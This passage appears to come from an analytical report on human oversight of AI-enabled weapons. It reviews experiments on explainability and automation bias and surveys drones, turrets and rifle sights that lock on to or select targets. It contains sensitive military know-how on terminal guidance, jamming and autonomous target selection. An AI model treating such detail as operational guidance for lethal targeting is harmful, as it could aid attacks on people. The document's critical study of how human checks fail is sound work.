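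Many studies address a similar question. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) had 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rate 60 pairs of images and heat maps on whether the map gave enough information and whether it made them trust the classification. These ratings help compare how clear the maps are, but a clear map for a wrong classification could earn a high trust score.

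A stricter test is whether people can predict what the model will do. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study in which participants learned about an image classifier from examples, then predicted its decisions on new images without help. During learning, one group saw explanations, another saw none, and a third saw maps that marked visually striking areas regardless of what the classifier had used. The third group was worse at predicting the classifier's decisions than the group that saw no explanations. An operator who receives a plausible but irrelevant heat map may therefore be worse at predicting the system than one who receives only the label.

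Researchers also need to separate good reliance on a machine's advice from blind reliance. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), which tests interfaces for spotting cyberattacks on drones, records each person's decision before and after they see the advice. It measures how often people who were wrong at first switched to follow correct advice, and how often people who were right at first resisted wrong advice.

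An invented example shows why both measures matter. Suppose the operator is initially wrong and the machine right on 30 images, and the operator is initially right and the machine wrong on another 20. Without explanations, the operator switches to the machine's answer on 24 of the 30 and keeps the right answer on 12 of the 20, for a total of 36 correct answers. With explanations, the operator switches on 27 of the 30 and keeps the right answer on 8 of the 20, for a total of 35. The operator would probably say that the explanations helped, but follows the machine more often and makes one more mistake.

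None of these experiments tested trained targeting crews working with military sensors. A crew that used the same explanations every day might learn when to distrust them. Still, the results give little reason to count a heat map as a safeguard until somebody has tested it with the operators who will use it and the kind of images they will see.

### Features to check and another sensor

An operator can dispute a list of features more easily than a heat map. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses a task in which people decide whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. A recogniser could report such features as a list. For the lorry it might list "long tubes: yes; tubes mounted on a turntable: not visible; stabilising legs: not visible". An operator who knows launchers would see that the recogniser had found only long tubes,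 which both launchers and pipe lorries carry.

The list is useful only if the model's answer depends on it. If a separate program writes the list after the model has decided, the reasons may be as irrelevant as the uninformative maps in *Sparks of Explainability*. The features must also be visible at the available resolution. Some of the most important distinctions, such as between a fighter and a farmer in similar clothes, may have no reliable visible features.

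When the picture is ambiguous, checking with another sensor will usually help more than a better explanation of the first sensor's output. A drone sent to the lorry could settle the question in seconds if it arrives while the men are unloading. The new sensor should measure something different, from another angle, and should not take its position from the same navigation signal. It also helps if the person reading it does not yet know the first answer, since someone told to look for a launcher may see one where there is none. The second check takes time, and the drone may come under fire.

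### Should a machine act only on what a person could check?

Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, argues in the podcast *Predictability & understanding technology* (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021) that people, not machines, are responsible for attacks. To judge an attack properly, they have to anticipate what the weapon will strike in a particular place and period, so they must be able to describe the outside conditions that will make it apply force. With some trained models, the user can say only that the weapon attacks things that look like tanks, "in some totally abstract and unexplainable way". Moyes suggests that such models may be an unacceptable basis for target profiles.

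This does not require users to read computer code, and it does not rule out fast weapons. A captain can state the speed and course limits that trigger a ship's gun, even though nobody could check an incoming missile against them in time. A stricter rule would let a machine act only on inputs that a person could examine in each case. That would exclude the gun in automatic mode and most other missile defences.

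Opponents of either rule can answer that armed forces buy these machines to detect what people cannot perceive. Averaging 100 video frames makes a steady signal ten times stronger relative to random noise, so a heat source one-fifth as strong as the noise in a single frame ends up twice as strong as the remaining noise. A trained model can combine many such faint cues, some of which have no name. A model limited to features that a person can see and describe will miss the best-hidden targets. The enemy can see those features too and build them into a decoy. Puscas notes that models whose results are easy to explain are far less powerful than opaque ones.

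The two sides conflict less if searching and attacking follow different rules. A machine could search with every faint cue it has, while an attack would need evidence that a person can examine. This is possible because checking is often much easier than finding. Once Maven's algorithm had picked out the person in the bushes in Somalia, for example, an analyst could look at that spot, however the algorithm had found it. Some real targets would escape because only the machine could detect them. That seems acceptable for a parked vehicle, since another sensor can check it. It would not be acceptable for an incoming missile, so the decision to fire has to rely on the describable speed and course limits instead.

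### Predicting without explaining

Some writers think the attention to explanations is misplaced. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, writes that people want military AI to behave predictably and for reasons they can understand. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that users mainly need the predictability. A soldier who knows when a weapon will and won't work can use it responsibly without knowing why. Explanations mostly help the engineers who design the system and diagnose its faults. Wood compares advanced AI to animals in combat roles, and the comparison is apt because a handler can learn when a dog is reliable without understanding how it smells explosives.

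Wood also fears that explanations could make people feel that a system is less likely to err. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance* reports a rise in confidence without a rise in accuracy, which fits that concern. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, take nearly the opposite view and treat understanding how a system makes decisions as a condition of meaningful human control. Taken literally, that condition would be hard to meet even when working with a dog or a human colleague. Singh's more practical version, the "Comprehension Test", requires the operator to know the system's inputs, general logic and shortcomings, but not its code.

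An operator's predictions are based on how a system has behaved so far, so they can fail when conditions change. William Boothby, a former legal officer in the Royal Air Force, asks in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) whether good test results are enough when a system might be reaching right answers for wrong reasons. A model that recognised launchers by the mud around them would pass every test in a muddy spring and fail in a dry summer. A soldier who trained with it that spring would be wrongly confident that it would work in the summer. An explanation might have revealed that the model relied on mud, but it would have been most useful to the testers, which supports Wood's view of who needs explanations.

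Boothby accepts that people make mistakes too, but argues that others can usually identify and understand a human error and learn from it, which may not be possible with an AI process. Spazian and colleagues report that predictability depends on the user, the system and the surroundings, and has no universal measure. A factory therefore cannot certify it as a fixed property, and a unit that moves from desert to forest may need to learn its equipment again.

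Training could show operators the software's failures as well as its successes. An operator who has watched it label twenty lorries carrying pipes as launchers can predict, without a heat map, that it will mislabel the next one. That experience doesn't help when a lorry carries a load that nobody has tested. The operator then needs to see the image, know when it was taken and have enough time to examine it.

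## Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

An operator with a clear picture and time to study it may still approve a wrong label. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving an attack on the pipe lorry. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not show it, such as a real launcher with no symbol on the map.

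Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. If reviewers miss a fifth of the errors, 20 wrong recommendations get through, or 2% of the total. If they defer to the machine in two-thirds of those cases, 67 get through, or 6.7%. In general,

wrong recommendations approved = machine's error rate × share of its errors that reviewers accept.

Tests of the software alone can measure the first factor, but the second requires experiments with people. Most participants in these experiments have been students or members of the public.

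### Watching instead of doing

Skitka's *Automation*, a report on psychological experiments for NASA, describes one of the clearest tests. Eighty undergraduates flew a simple simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered a red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid failed to report six and gave wrong instructions on six others. The experimenters told the students that the aid could be wrong, but that the gauges and map were always right.

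Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to report, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the gauges or map contradicted every one. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

These students underestimated the aid's reliability. Its announcements and its instructions were each 94% reliable, but the students put both figures at about 82%. An operator who admits that the software makes mistakes may therefore still follow it. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges made more errors of both kinds.

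The aid still improved the overall result. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those who worked without it. But the aid was right on 88, so students with the aid did barely better than the aid alone. The unaided students responded correctly to almost all of the 12 events that the aid got wrong. If the aided students had done as well on those 12 and kept their own score on the other 88, they would have reached about 95.

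People also lose track of a task when they only monitor it, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem. In an early experiment, an expert system handled a navigation task and then failed. People with poorer situational awareness took longer to decide what to do, most likely because they had been receiving information passively instead of working with it. SA Technologies, Endsley's company, distinguishes between detecting that a system has failed and understanding its state. An operator who takes over from a failed targeting system has to do both before making any useful decision.

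One possible remedy is to leave part of the work to the person. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and Kaber, examined arrangements between manual and fully automatic control. Other researchers had suggested these arrangements as a way to keep operators involved.

Professional pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of airliners with computerised cockpits fly simulated routes on which the automation sometimes failed. When they described their decisions afterwards, the pilots were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An operator's sincere statement that the video confirmed the label is therefore weak evidence that it did. Investigators would do better to look at a recording of the screen.

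### Choosing a missile

In the early 2000s the US Navy was developing a Tomahawk cruise missile that crews could redirect in flight. The Navy expected to launch as many as 128 missiles in one strike, so somebody would have to choose quickly which one to send to a newly discovered target. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested whether a computer should recommend which missile to send.

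Sixty-four engineering undergraduates chose which missile to redirect to a new target. They used a printed table of missiles and targets that showed which missiles could reach the new target and how much time remained to redirect each one. Each student made one decision with the table alone and another with symbols that ranked the possible missiles. The experimenters gave half of the students intelligence that the ranking did not reflect and that made the recommended missile the wrong choice.

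The ranking made the students faster, whether it was right or wrong. It had no significant effect on accuracy overall, but students chose the wrong missile significantly more often when the ranking was wrong than when it was right. Cummings and Guerlain responded by removing the ranking from their next prototype. The computer would still work out which missiles could reach the target, a tedious calculation with a definite answer, and the operator would choose among them.

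Each student made only one ranked decision, so the experiment gives only a rough idea of how strong the effect is. The situation it tested is realistic, though, because a commander may know about a pause in the fighting or an expected second target that nobody has entered into the software.

### Simulated decisions to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. They tested 135 people from a university sample in a laboratory and 423 people online, none of whom took part as soldiers.

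In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey images for 650 milliseconds each, with a symbol marking each image as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but participants did not know that its opinions were random.

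When the robot disagreed, people changed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online. Accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. The robot's appearance had little effect. Online participants changed their identification in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box.

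Changing an answer can be reasonable. Suppose a person is 55% sure and believes that the robot is right 80% of the time. After a disagreement, the person should put the chance that their own answer was right at (0.55 × 0.2) ÷ (0.55 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.8), or about 23%. The participants' mistake was to assume without evidence that the robot was good at the task. On average they rated it as more capable than themselves.

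Participants also could not check their answers against the image, because it had reappeared without its symbol. Their position was closer to that of an operator who has only a label on a map than to that of an analyst watching live video. Holbrook and his colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedures. The two-thirds figure also covers every disagreement, including those in which the robot happened to be right, and participants were less likely to change a correct first answer than a wrong one.

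### Cadets and the public

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a task in which they could check the advice they received. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

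People who knew least about AI had a 20% probability of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to people who know enough to feel confident about AI but not enough to recognise its limits. These figures measure willingness to change an answer, not how often people made mistakes, and people who rarely change an answer will also reject some good corrections.

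In 2025, *What is Human in Judgment?* repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. On the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in about 8% of cases and the comparison group in about 18%. These figures are adjusted for differences such as practice scores.

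Those percentages include rounds in which the person's first answer was wrong and matched the advice, so they had no right answer to abandon. If first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds (77% for cadets and 52% for the public), cadets gave up about 11% of their right answers and the public about 35%. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit, but they are the better figures to compare with the robot experiment.

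The cadets' military education may have helped, but the experiment could not isolate its effect because the cadets also knew more about AI and took the survey three years later, after chatbots had become common. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that testing was unfinished. The adviser described as tested was no more accurate, although trusting a tested system more would be sensible outside the laboratory. A misleading test certificate might therefore affect trained officers more than the public, whose behaviour hardly changed with the description.

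In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had spent three months on command exercises with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then chose among five ways to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in a fictional war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 48% changed their choice, and the rate was almost the same for robot and human advisers. Of those 30 cadets, 28 changed again when the adviser recommended the opposite. The choice had no correct answer, so the study shows influence rather than failure to catch an error. No comparison group answered three times without advice, so it is also hard to know how many cadets would have changed their minds anyway.

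None of these experiments tested experienced targeting officers at their own work. Applying the measured rates to the system with 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations shows roughly how much the results differ.

| People tested | Share of wrong advice followed | Wrong recommendations that get through |
|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets, *What is Human in Judgment?* | 8% | 8 |
| Young, university-educated public, same study | 18% | 18 |
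| Students who had learned about automation bias, Skitka | 43% | 43 |
| Students with ordinary training, Skitka | 64% | 64 |
| Online participants, Holbrook and colleagues | 67% of all disagreements | 67 |

The groups in the table cannot be ranked because their tasks differed. The people in the aircraft experiment could see the relevant features and had no other task. Skitka's students had reliable gauges but were busy with a joystick, and Holbrook's participants had only their memory to rely on. Whether reviewers have access to evidence and enough attention to use it may matter as much as who they are.

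### Why the same reviewer can do much worse

Time pressure can raise the share of errors that reviewers miss even when every check works. Suppose 10% of recommendations are wrong, and a full check takes 60 seconds and always exposes a wrong one. A reviewer with an average of 48 seconds per case can check 80% of them. If the rest go through unchecked, 2% of all recommendations will be errors that the reviewer missed. With 20 seconds per case, the reviewer can check only a third, and the figure rises to 6.7%.

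People may also rely more on the machine when they are rushed. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues found that people planning missile strikes used the automation significantly more often under time pressure, though their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly.

Checking feels pointless when errors are rare. If each check takes 30 seconds, a reviewer finds an error about every five minutes when one recommendation in ten is wrong, but has to work for more than eight hours to find one when the rate is one in 1,000. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that reported that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

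A more accurate machine is usually still the safer choice. If it errs once in 1,000 cases and reviewers accept two-thirds of its errors, they accept a wrong recommendation in fewer than 0.07% of cases, far below the 2% for careful reviewers with the less accurate machine. The danger comes when conditions change, as they did for Maven's algorithms in the Philippines. If the error rate rises to 10% and reviewers keep the habits they formed when errors were rare, they accept a wrong recommendation in 6.7% of cases until somebody notices.

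The least obvious cause is that the reviewer and the machine rely on the same evidence. Suppose a reviewer, working alone, misreads 200 of 1,000 pictures. If these mistakes are unrelated to the machine's, 20 of them will fall on the machine's 100 errors, which gives the 2% figure. But a snow-covered truck or a good decoy is hard for both to identify. If the reviewer misreads 67 of the 100 pictures that fooled the machine and 133 of the other 900, the total is still 200, but 6.7% of recommendations are wrong and get through. Reviewers tested on their own would get the same score in both cases, so testers have to measure how reviewers do on the pictures the machine gets wrong.

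### When people reject good advice

A reviewer can also be too suspicious, a tendency that researchers call algorithm aversion. In the running example, 900 of the 1,000 recommendations are right. A reviewer might catch 80 of the 100 errors but also reject 90 of the correct recommendations. Rejecting a correct recommendation about a parked launcher may cause a delay while somebody takes another look, but rejecting one about an incoming missile may let it hit the ship.

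*What is Human in Judgment?* reports that cadets and the public both rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably doesn't measure distrust, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of them, which makes roughly 520 rounds with advice, and the analysis counts 516. A cadet who was right, learned that the AI agreed and kept the answer would therefore count as having rejected correct advice.

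Horowitz and Kahn cite better evidence from earlier research, which found that people trust a system less after it fails, even if it is normally very reliable, and that people who are confident in their own ability can reject good advice. An operator who has just seen the software mislabel a bus might ignore its next warning, even though that warning is as likely to be right as one given before the mistake.

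Cummings and Guerlain describe a study by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on their aircraft, with or without a decision aid. Pilots with the aid performed better than those without it when the aid was right, and worse when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that, unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should display the aircraft's condition and leave the pilot to choose the response. Perfect reliability is a demanding standard, and applying it everywhere would give up the benefit in the more common cases where the aid is right.

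### What training and forced judgment change

Skitka's second experiment compared several remedies among 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. The researchers told some students that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must. They taught a third group about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them, and also told this group to verify every instruction. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction.

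Only the lesson about bias made a significant difference. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training and 3.31 after the order to verify. The lesson did not reduce errors of omission. The "Verify" prompt had no measurable effect on either kind of error, and neither did a second person. The second student also had arithmetic problems to do, so a colleague with no other task might do better. But people in many command posts are busy too, and a second signature on an approval form doesn't by itself mean that another person has checked the machine's output.

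Holding people accountable did not reliably help either. Mosier and colleagues found that telling pilots they would be accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but an organisation cannot easily create that feeling with an instruction. Long experience does not fully protect people from following bad advice. Wrong advice from software made radiologists of all experience levels less accurate at reading mammograms, though the less experienced were more likely to follow it.

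Another approach is to make people form their own judgment before they see the machine's. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Zana Buçinca and others in which measures that forced people to think analytically, such as making them deliberate before the advice appeared or showing it only on request, reduced overtrust in an AI that helped to plan healthy meals. But Holbrook's own participants had committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. An independent first answer probably helps more when the person has good evidence for it and can recheck that evidence.

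Better training also has to fit the equipment. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. It recommends qualification standards for what users must understand about a system, which would at least let a commander find out who is ready to supervise it.

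Periods of work without the machine could help crews keep their own skills, but may not correct errors they have already learned from it. In the three experiments of *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had classified images with help from a biased AI kept making its errors when they continued without it. In the third experiment, these errors did not decline during the unassisted phase, and the bias extended to ambiguous images. A targeting crew whose software mislabelled pipe lorries as launchers could keep making the same mistake after losing the software to jamming.

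## Which steps do today's AI-enabled weapons carry out themselves?

People can catch a machine's mistake only at the steps they take part in. In most AI-enabled weapons that armed forces used or ordered in 2025 and 2026, a person chooses the target and software does the aiming. A few weapons choose their own targets within an area set by a person. Manufacturers often call both kinds autonomous, so the word is a poor guide to who decides what to attack.

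### Drones that hold a marked target

Both sides in Ukraine rely heavily on FPV (first-person-view) drones, small aircraft that carry explosives and are steered by a pilot using video from an onboard camera. The last part of the flight is often the hardest. Hills can block the radio signal, and CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes portable Russian jammers that cut the link within 200 to 300 metres of whatever they protect. The signal can also lag by two or three seconds, in which time a truck driving at 15 metres per second covers 30 to 45 metres.

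Terminal guidance lets a drone finish an attack without the pilot. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a demonstration of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The pilot flew towards a car that an employee was driving and selected it as the target. Once the software had locked on, he let go of the control stick and the drone flew itself to the car. The software can take over for the last 500 metres.

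In The Fourth Law's module, which costs about $70, one program follows the target from frame to frame and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps correcting the target's outline. Simpler software follows a patch of pixels and can lose a vehicle that drives into shadow. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* reports that the company's main improvement was software that recognises the vehicle itself, so the drone stays locked on when the vehicle passes through shadows or treelines.

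VGI-9, another widely used system, also helps the pilot fly through jamming on the way to the target. The screen shows how strong the interference is, and a cruise-control mode holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. The pilot then finds a target and locks on. While the link lasts, the pilot can still adjust the drone's course, for instance towards thinner armour. If the link fails, the drone continues towards the target on its own.

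These drones are semi-autonomous under the US directive because the pilot selects the individual target, as a soldier with a Javelin does. Their AI is modest. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes terminal guidance and target locking as predictable tasks that need little processing power, and the Kyiv Independent compares last-mile targeting to the focus tracking on a decent camera.

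Locking on early protects the attack from jamming but leaves the pilot less sure what the target is, unless a reconnaissance drone has already had a closer look. If the camera's picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 40 degrees, a truck 2.5 metres wide takes up 22 pixels at 300 metres. At 1 kilometre it takes up between 6 and 7, fewer than the 8 that Johnson's observers needed to tell a tank from a truck. Many FPV drones have worse cameras.

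The situation around the target can change after the lock. A drone flying at 25 metres per second takes 20 seconds to cover 500 metres. If the link fails at the start of that run and an ambulance then pulls up beside the truck, nobody can call off the attack.

### How much does terminal guidance raise the hit rate?

In a CSIS report, Kateryna Bondar writes that the software raises the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. She took these figures from interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, several of whom agreed on them, and not from a trial in which similar pilots flew similar missions with and without the software.

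Yaroslav Azhnyuk, The Fourth Law's founder, gave the Kyiv Independent a nearly identical result, a rise from 20% to 80%. His figures were preliminary and came from one brigade that used his products. CSIS had also interviewed him, so his figures may not independently support Bondar's.

The size of the gain depends on the pilot's skill. Bondar's interviewees estimated a hit rate of 10 to 15% for most cheap FPV missions, but 30 to 50% for highly skilled pilots. Going from 12.5% to 75% gives an ordinary pilot six times as many hits, while going from 40% to 75% gives a skilled pilot slightly less than twice as many. If skilled units received the modules first, comparing them with the average unit would overstate the software's effect, because some of the difference would come from the pilots' skill.

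The hit rate also depends on which flights are counted. If 30 of every 100 drones crash, get lost or are shot down before anyone can lock on to a target, even perfect terminal guidance could produce only 70 hits. A rate of 70 to 80% therefore means either that very few drones fail on the way or that the count leaves those failures out. CSIS also reports that attacks now take one or two drones per target, down from eight or nine. The percentages imply about the same numbers (1 ÷ 0.75 is 1.3, and 1 ÷ 0.12 is 8.3), so this may be the same estimate in another form.

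These drones may hit a target without destroying it. Ukrainian forces expect them to strike within a "reasonable radius", which for a tank means somewhere on the vehicle, but not necessarily where the armour is thin.

The improvement is credible because the software removes two known causes of failure, jamming near the target and the delay in the pilot's controls. The exact multiple is much less certain. None of these figures measures how often the pilot marked the wrong object. They describe the inner loop, so a drone that hits the marked object counts as a success even if that object is a farmer's truck.

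Ukraine's forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of that year's total. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million, to have AI guidance. The estimate does not show how many were delivered. NPR reported that dozens of Ukrainian units were using the Lupynis drone by October 2026.

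### Weapons that search an area

The best-known report of a weapon choosing its own targets comes from Libya. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts described attacks there a year earlier on retreating soldiers and supply convoys, and named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, among the weapons involved. The panel wrote that such weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to the operator, "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". But it did not describe any attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its target, or say that one had killed anybody. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator has to select the target. Both accounts could be partly true if the drone has more than one mode, but no published flight record or study of the wreckage shows whether a Kargu-2 chose its own target in Libya.

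Evidence from Ukraine is better because investigators have recovered the weapons' computers. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that the V2U, a Russian drone, could use AI to search for and select targets. A more detailed case is that of a Russian Molniya drone that exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts believe nobody was flying the Molniya drone that killed three people. It was in a group of about six drones, none of which transmitted radio signals. The Molniya drones that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars. One computer was unencrypted and held images of the terrain for navigation and code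 showing which kinds of targets the software had been trained to attack.

The missing antennas rule out a remote pilot, but a drone that flies to fixed coordinates would not need an antenna either. The list of target types is stronger evidence that the software selected the target. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two such drones, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

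The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators directed the drone to a particular petrol station, and the software selected a target there in the last stretch of the flight. The software had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching them. The deaths therefore appear to have resulted from poor navigation rather than from the software mistaking a person or a house for a propane tank. A person had also chosen to attack a petrol station in a city, where a near miss was likely to kill somebody.

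This drone may not meet the US definition of an autonomous weapon. If the planners knew about the propane tanks and sent the drone where it would see no others, they had arguably selected a specific target group, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. If it would have attacked any propane tank it came across, it was autonomous. In either case, nobody could stop it after launch.

Russia may already be using AI-guided drones in large numbers. According to *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026), Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance, and some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, using small computers that cost about $100. The drones over Kyiv may not have chosen their own targets, since "autonomous guidance" can also mean navigating without satellites. Three days before the strike, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones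 Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) warned that AI-enabled Molniya drones might evade conventional drone detection systems. Detectors that rely on picking up a control signal can't find a drone that flies without one.

Ukraine is working on the same capability. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said that its forces were testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from those attacks. ZIR System, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its module detects targets automatically, locks on from 1 kilometre away and can, without communication, find and attack targets within a set zone. It can identify objects including infantry, tanks, minivans and civilian cars. This list does not show which of these objects a user can tell the drone to attack, and recognising civilian cars could help it to avoid them.

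LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports how soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade describe the Bumblebee, a drone from Swift Beat, a company run by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. They say its software can distinguish a particular target, lock on and guide the drone to impact, with or without a pilot. Their description doesn't establish that the drone chooses its own targets, because a person could have marked the target earlier.

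Distance makes it harder for a person to mark the target. RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, describes drones such as the American-developed Hornet, which fly 30 to 200 kilometres and then home in semi-autonomously on targets such as supply convoys. A test in western Ukraine suggests one way people could still choose the target at such ranges. A reconnaissance drone photographed a car from every side, and a cheap attack drone then used the pictures to find it. Rain blurred the attack drone's camera, and the drone went off course for about 20 minutes before finding the car without help. An operator could study such pictures before launch without jamming or time pressure, although different people might be in the car by the time the drone arrived.

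### Counter-drone guns and rifle sights

Bullfrog is a machine-gun turret for shooting down drones. Its maker, Allen Control Systems, announced in July 2026 that the US Marine Corps had selected it for a vehicle-mounted air defence system. Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026) describes it as detecting and tracking drones, then automatically aiming the gun. The law lecturer Elliot Winter cites it in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* as fielded hardware that meets the US definition of an autonomous weapon. But in 2024 the company told the magazine WIRED that an operator gave permission to fire, although the turret could work without one.

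Automatic aiming helps a gun hit drones, whoever gives permission to fire. UNITED24 Media's *US Marines roll out 10 AI gun turrets to stop Shaheds* gives an effective range of 800 metres for one version of the turret. A machine-gun bullet takes more than 1.5 seconds to fly that far. A drone crossing at 40 metres per second moves more than 60 metres in that time, and few people could judge by eye how far ahead to aim. If the same drone flies straight at the gun, it covers the 800 metres in 20 seconds, which is enough time for an operator to approve one shot but hardly ten.

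The company's claims about performance are harder to assess. It puts the cost of shooting down a drone at about $10. If a round costs about a dollar, that pays for ten rounds, or 0.7 seconds of fire at the gun's rate of 850 rounds a minute, so the gun would have to be very accurate. According to Unmanned Airspace, the company also says the US Army and Navy have already deployed Bullfrog. *US Army to test C-UAS auto turret for combat vehicles* (Roaten) describes something more limited, a $1.5 million Army contract to fit the turret to at least two combat vehicles for testing. Neither a deployment nor a test contract establishes how many drones the gun hits in battle.

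AI-assisted rifle sights leave more steps to the soldier. The British and US armies have bought one called SMASH from the Israeli company Smart Shooter, mainly to shoot at small drones. The software outlines possible targets in the sight. The soldier locks on to one, keeps the rifle pointed near it and holds the trigger back. The device blocks the shot until it calculates that the bullet will hit.

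With such a sight, the soldier permits the shot and the device determines when the weapon fires, usually very soon afterwards. Unlike the pilot of a jammed drone, the soldier is still looking at the target when the weapon fires, and can cancel the shot until then by letting go of the trigger. The sight does nothing to stop the soldier from misidentifying the target, and it makes a shot at the wrong target more likely to hit.

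### Uncrewed aircraft and boats

Two uncrewed combat aircraft shot down flying targets with missiles in late 2025. In November the Turkish company Baykar announced that its Kızılelma had destroyed a jet-powered target over the Black Sea, using its own radar and a Turkish missile. In December an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat, built by Boeing, destroyed a target drone with an American AIM-120 missile.

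In the Australian test, a fighter crew found and tracked the target with their own sensors and passed the data to the MQ-28, which moved into position. An operator on a radar aircraft supervised the MQ-28 and authorised the engagement. The MQ-28 then launched the missile. Everyone involved knew beforehand that the only target was a drone, so neither test shows much about identifying aircraft in a crowded sky, which the crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg failed to do.

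Ukraine's uncrewed armed boats have fired in battle, but with less autonomy. The country's military intelligence agency said that Magura boats shot down a Russian helicopter on 31 December 2024 and two Su-30 fighters in May 2025. An operator on shore steers the boat over a radio or satellite link, chooses a target aircraft through the boat's cameras and launches a heat-seeking missile. The missile then guides itself to the target, as heat-seeking missiles have done since the 1950s.

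A widely reported Ukrainian attack near Lyptsi in December 2024 used dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. CSIS points out that people controlled all the machines remotely.

### Why armed forces want to close the loop

Jamming is the most immediate reason to give drones more autonomy. Terminal guidance solves the problem only if the pilot can see the target before losing the link, and long-range jammers may cut the link well before that. Ukraine's own jamming interferes with its drones too. If the link is lost too early, the drone has to find a target by itself or the attack fails. Both armies also get around jamming without full autonomy by controlling drones through a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect. But the cable can snag, and its length limits how far the drone can fly.

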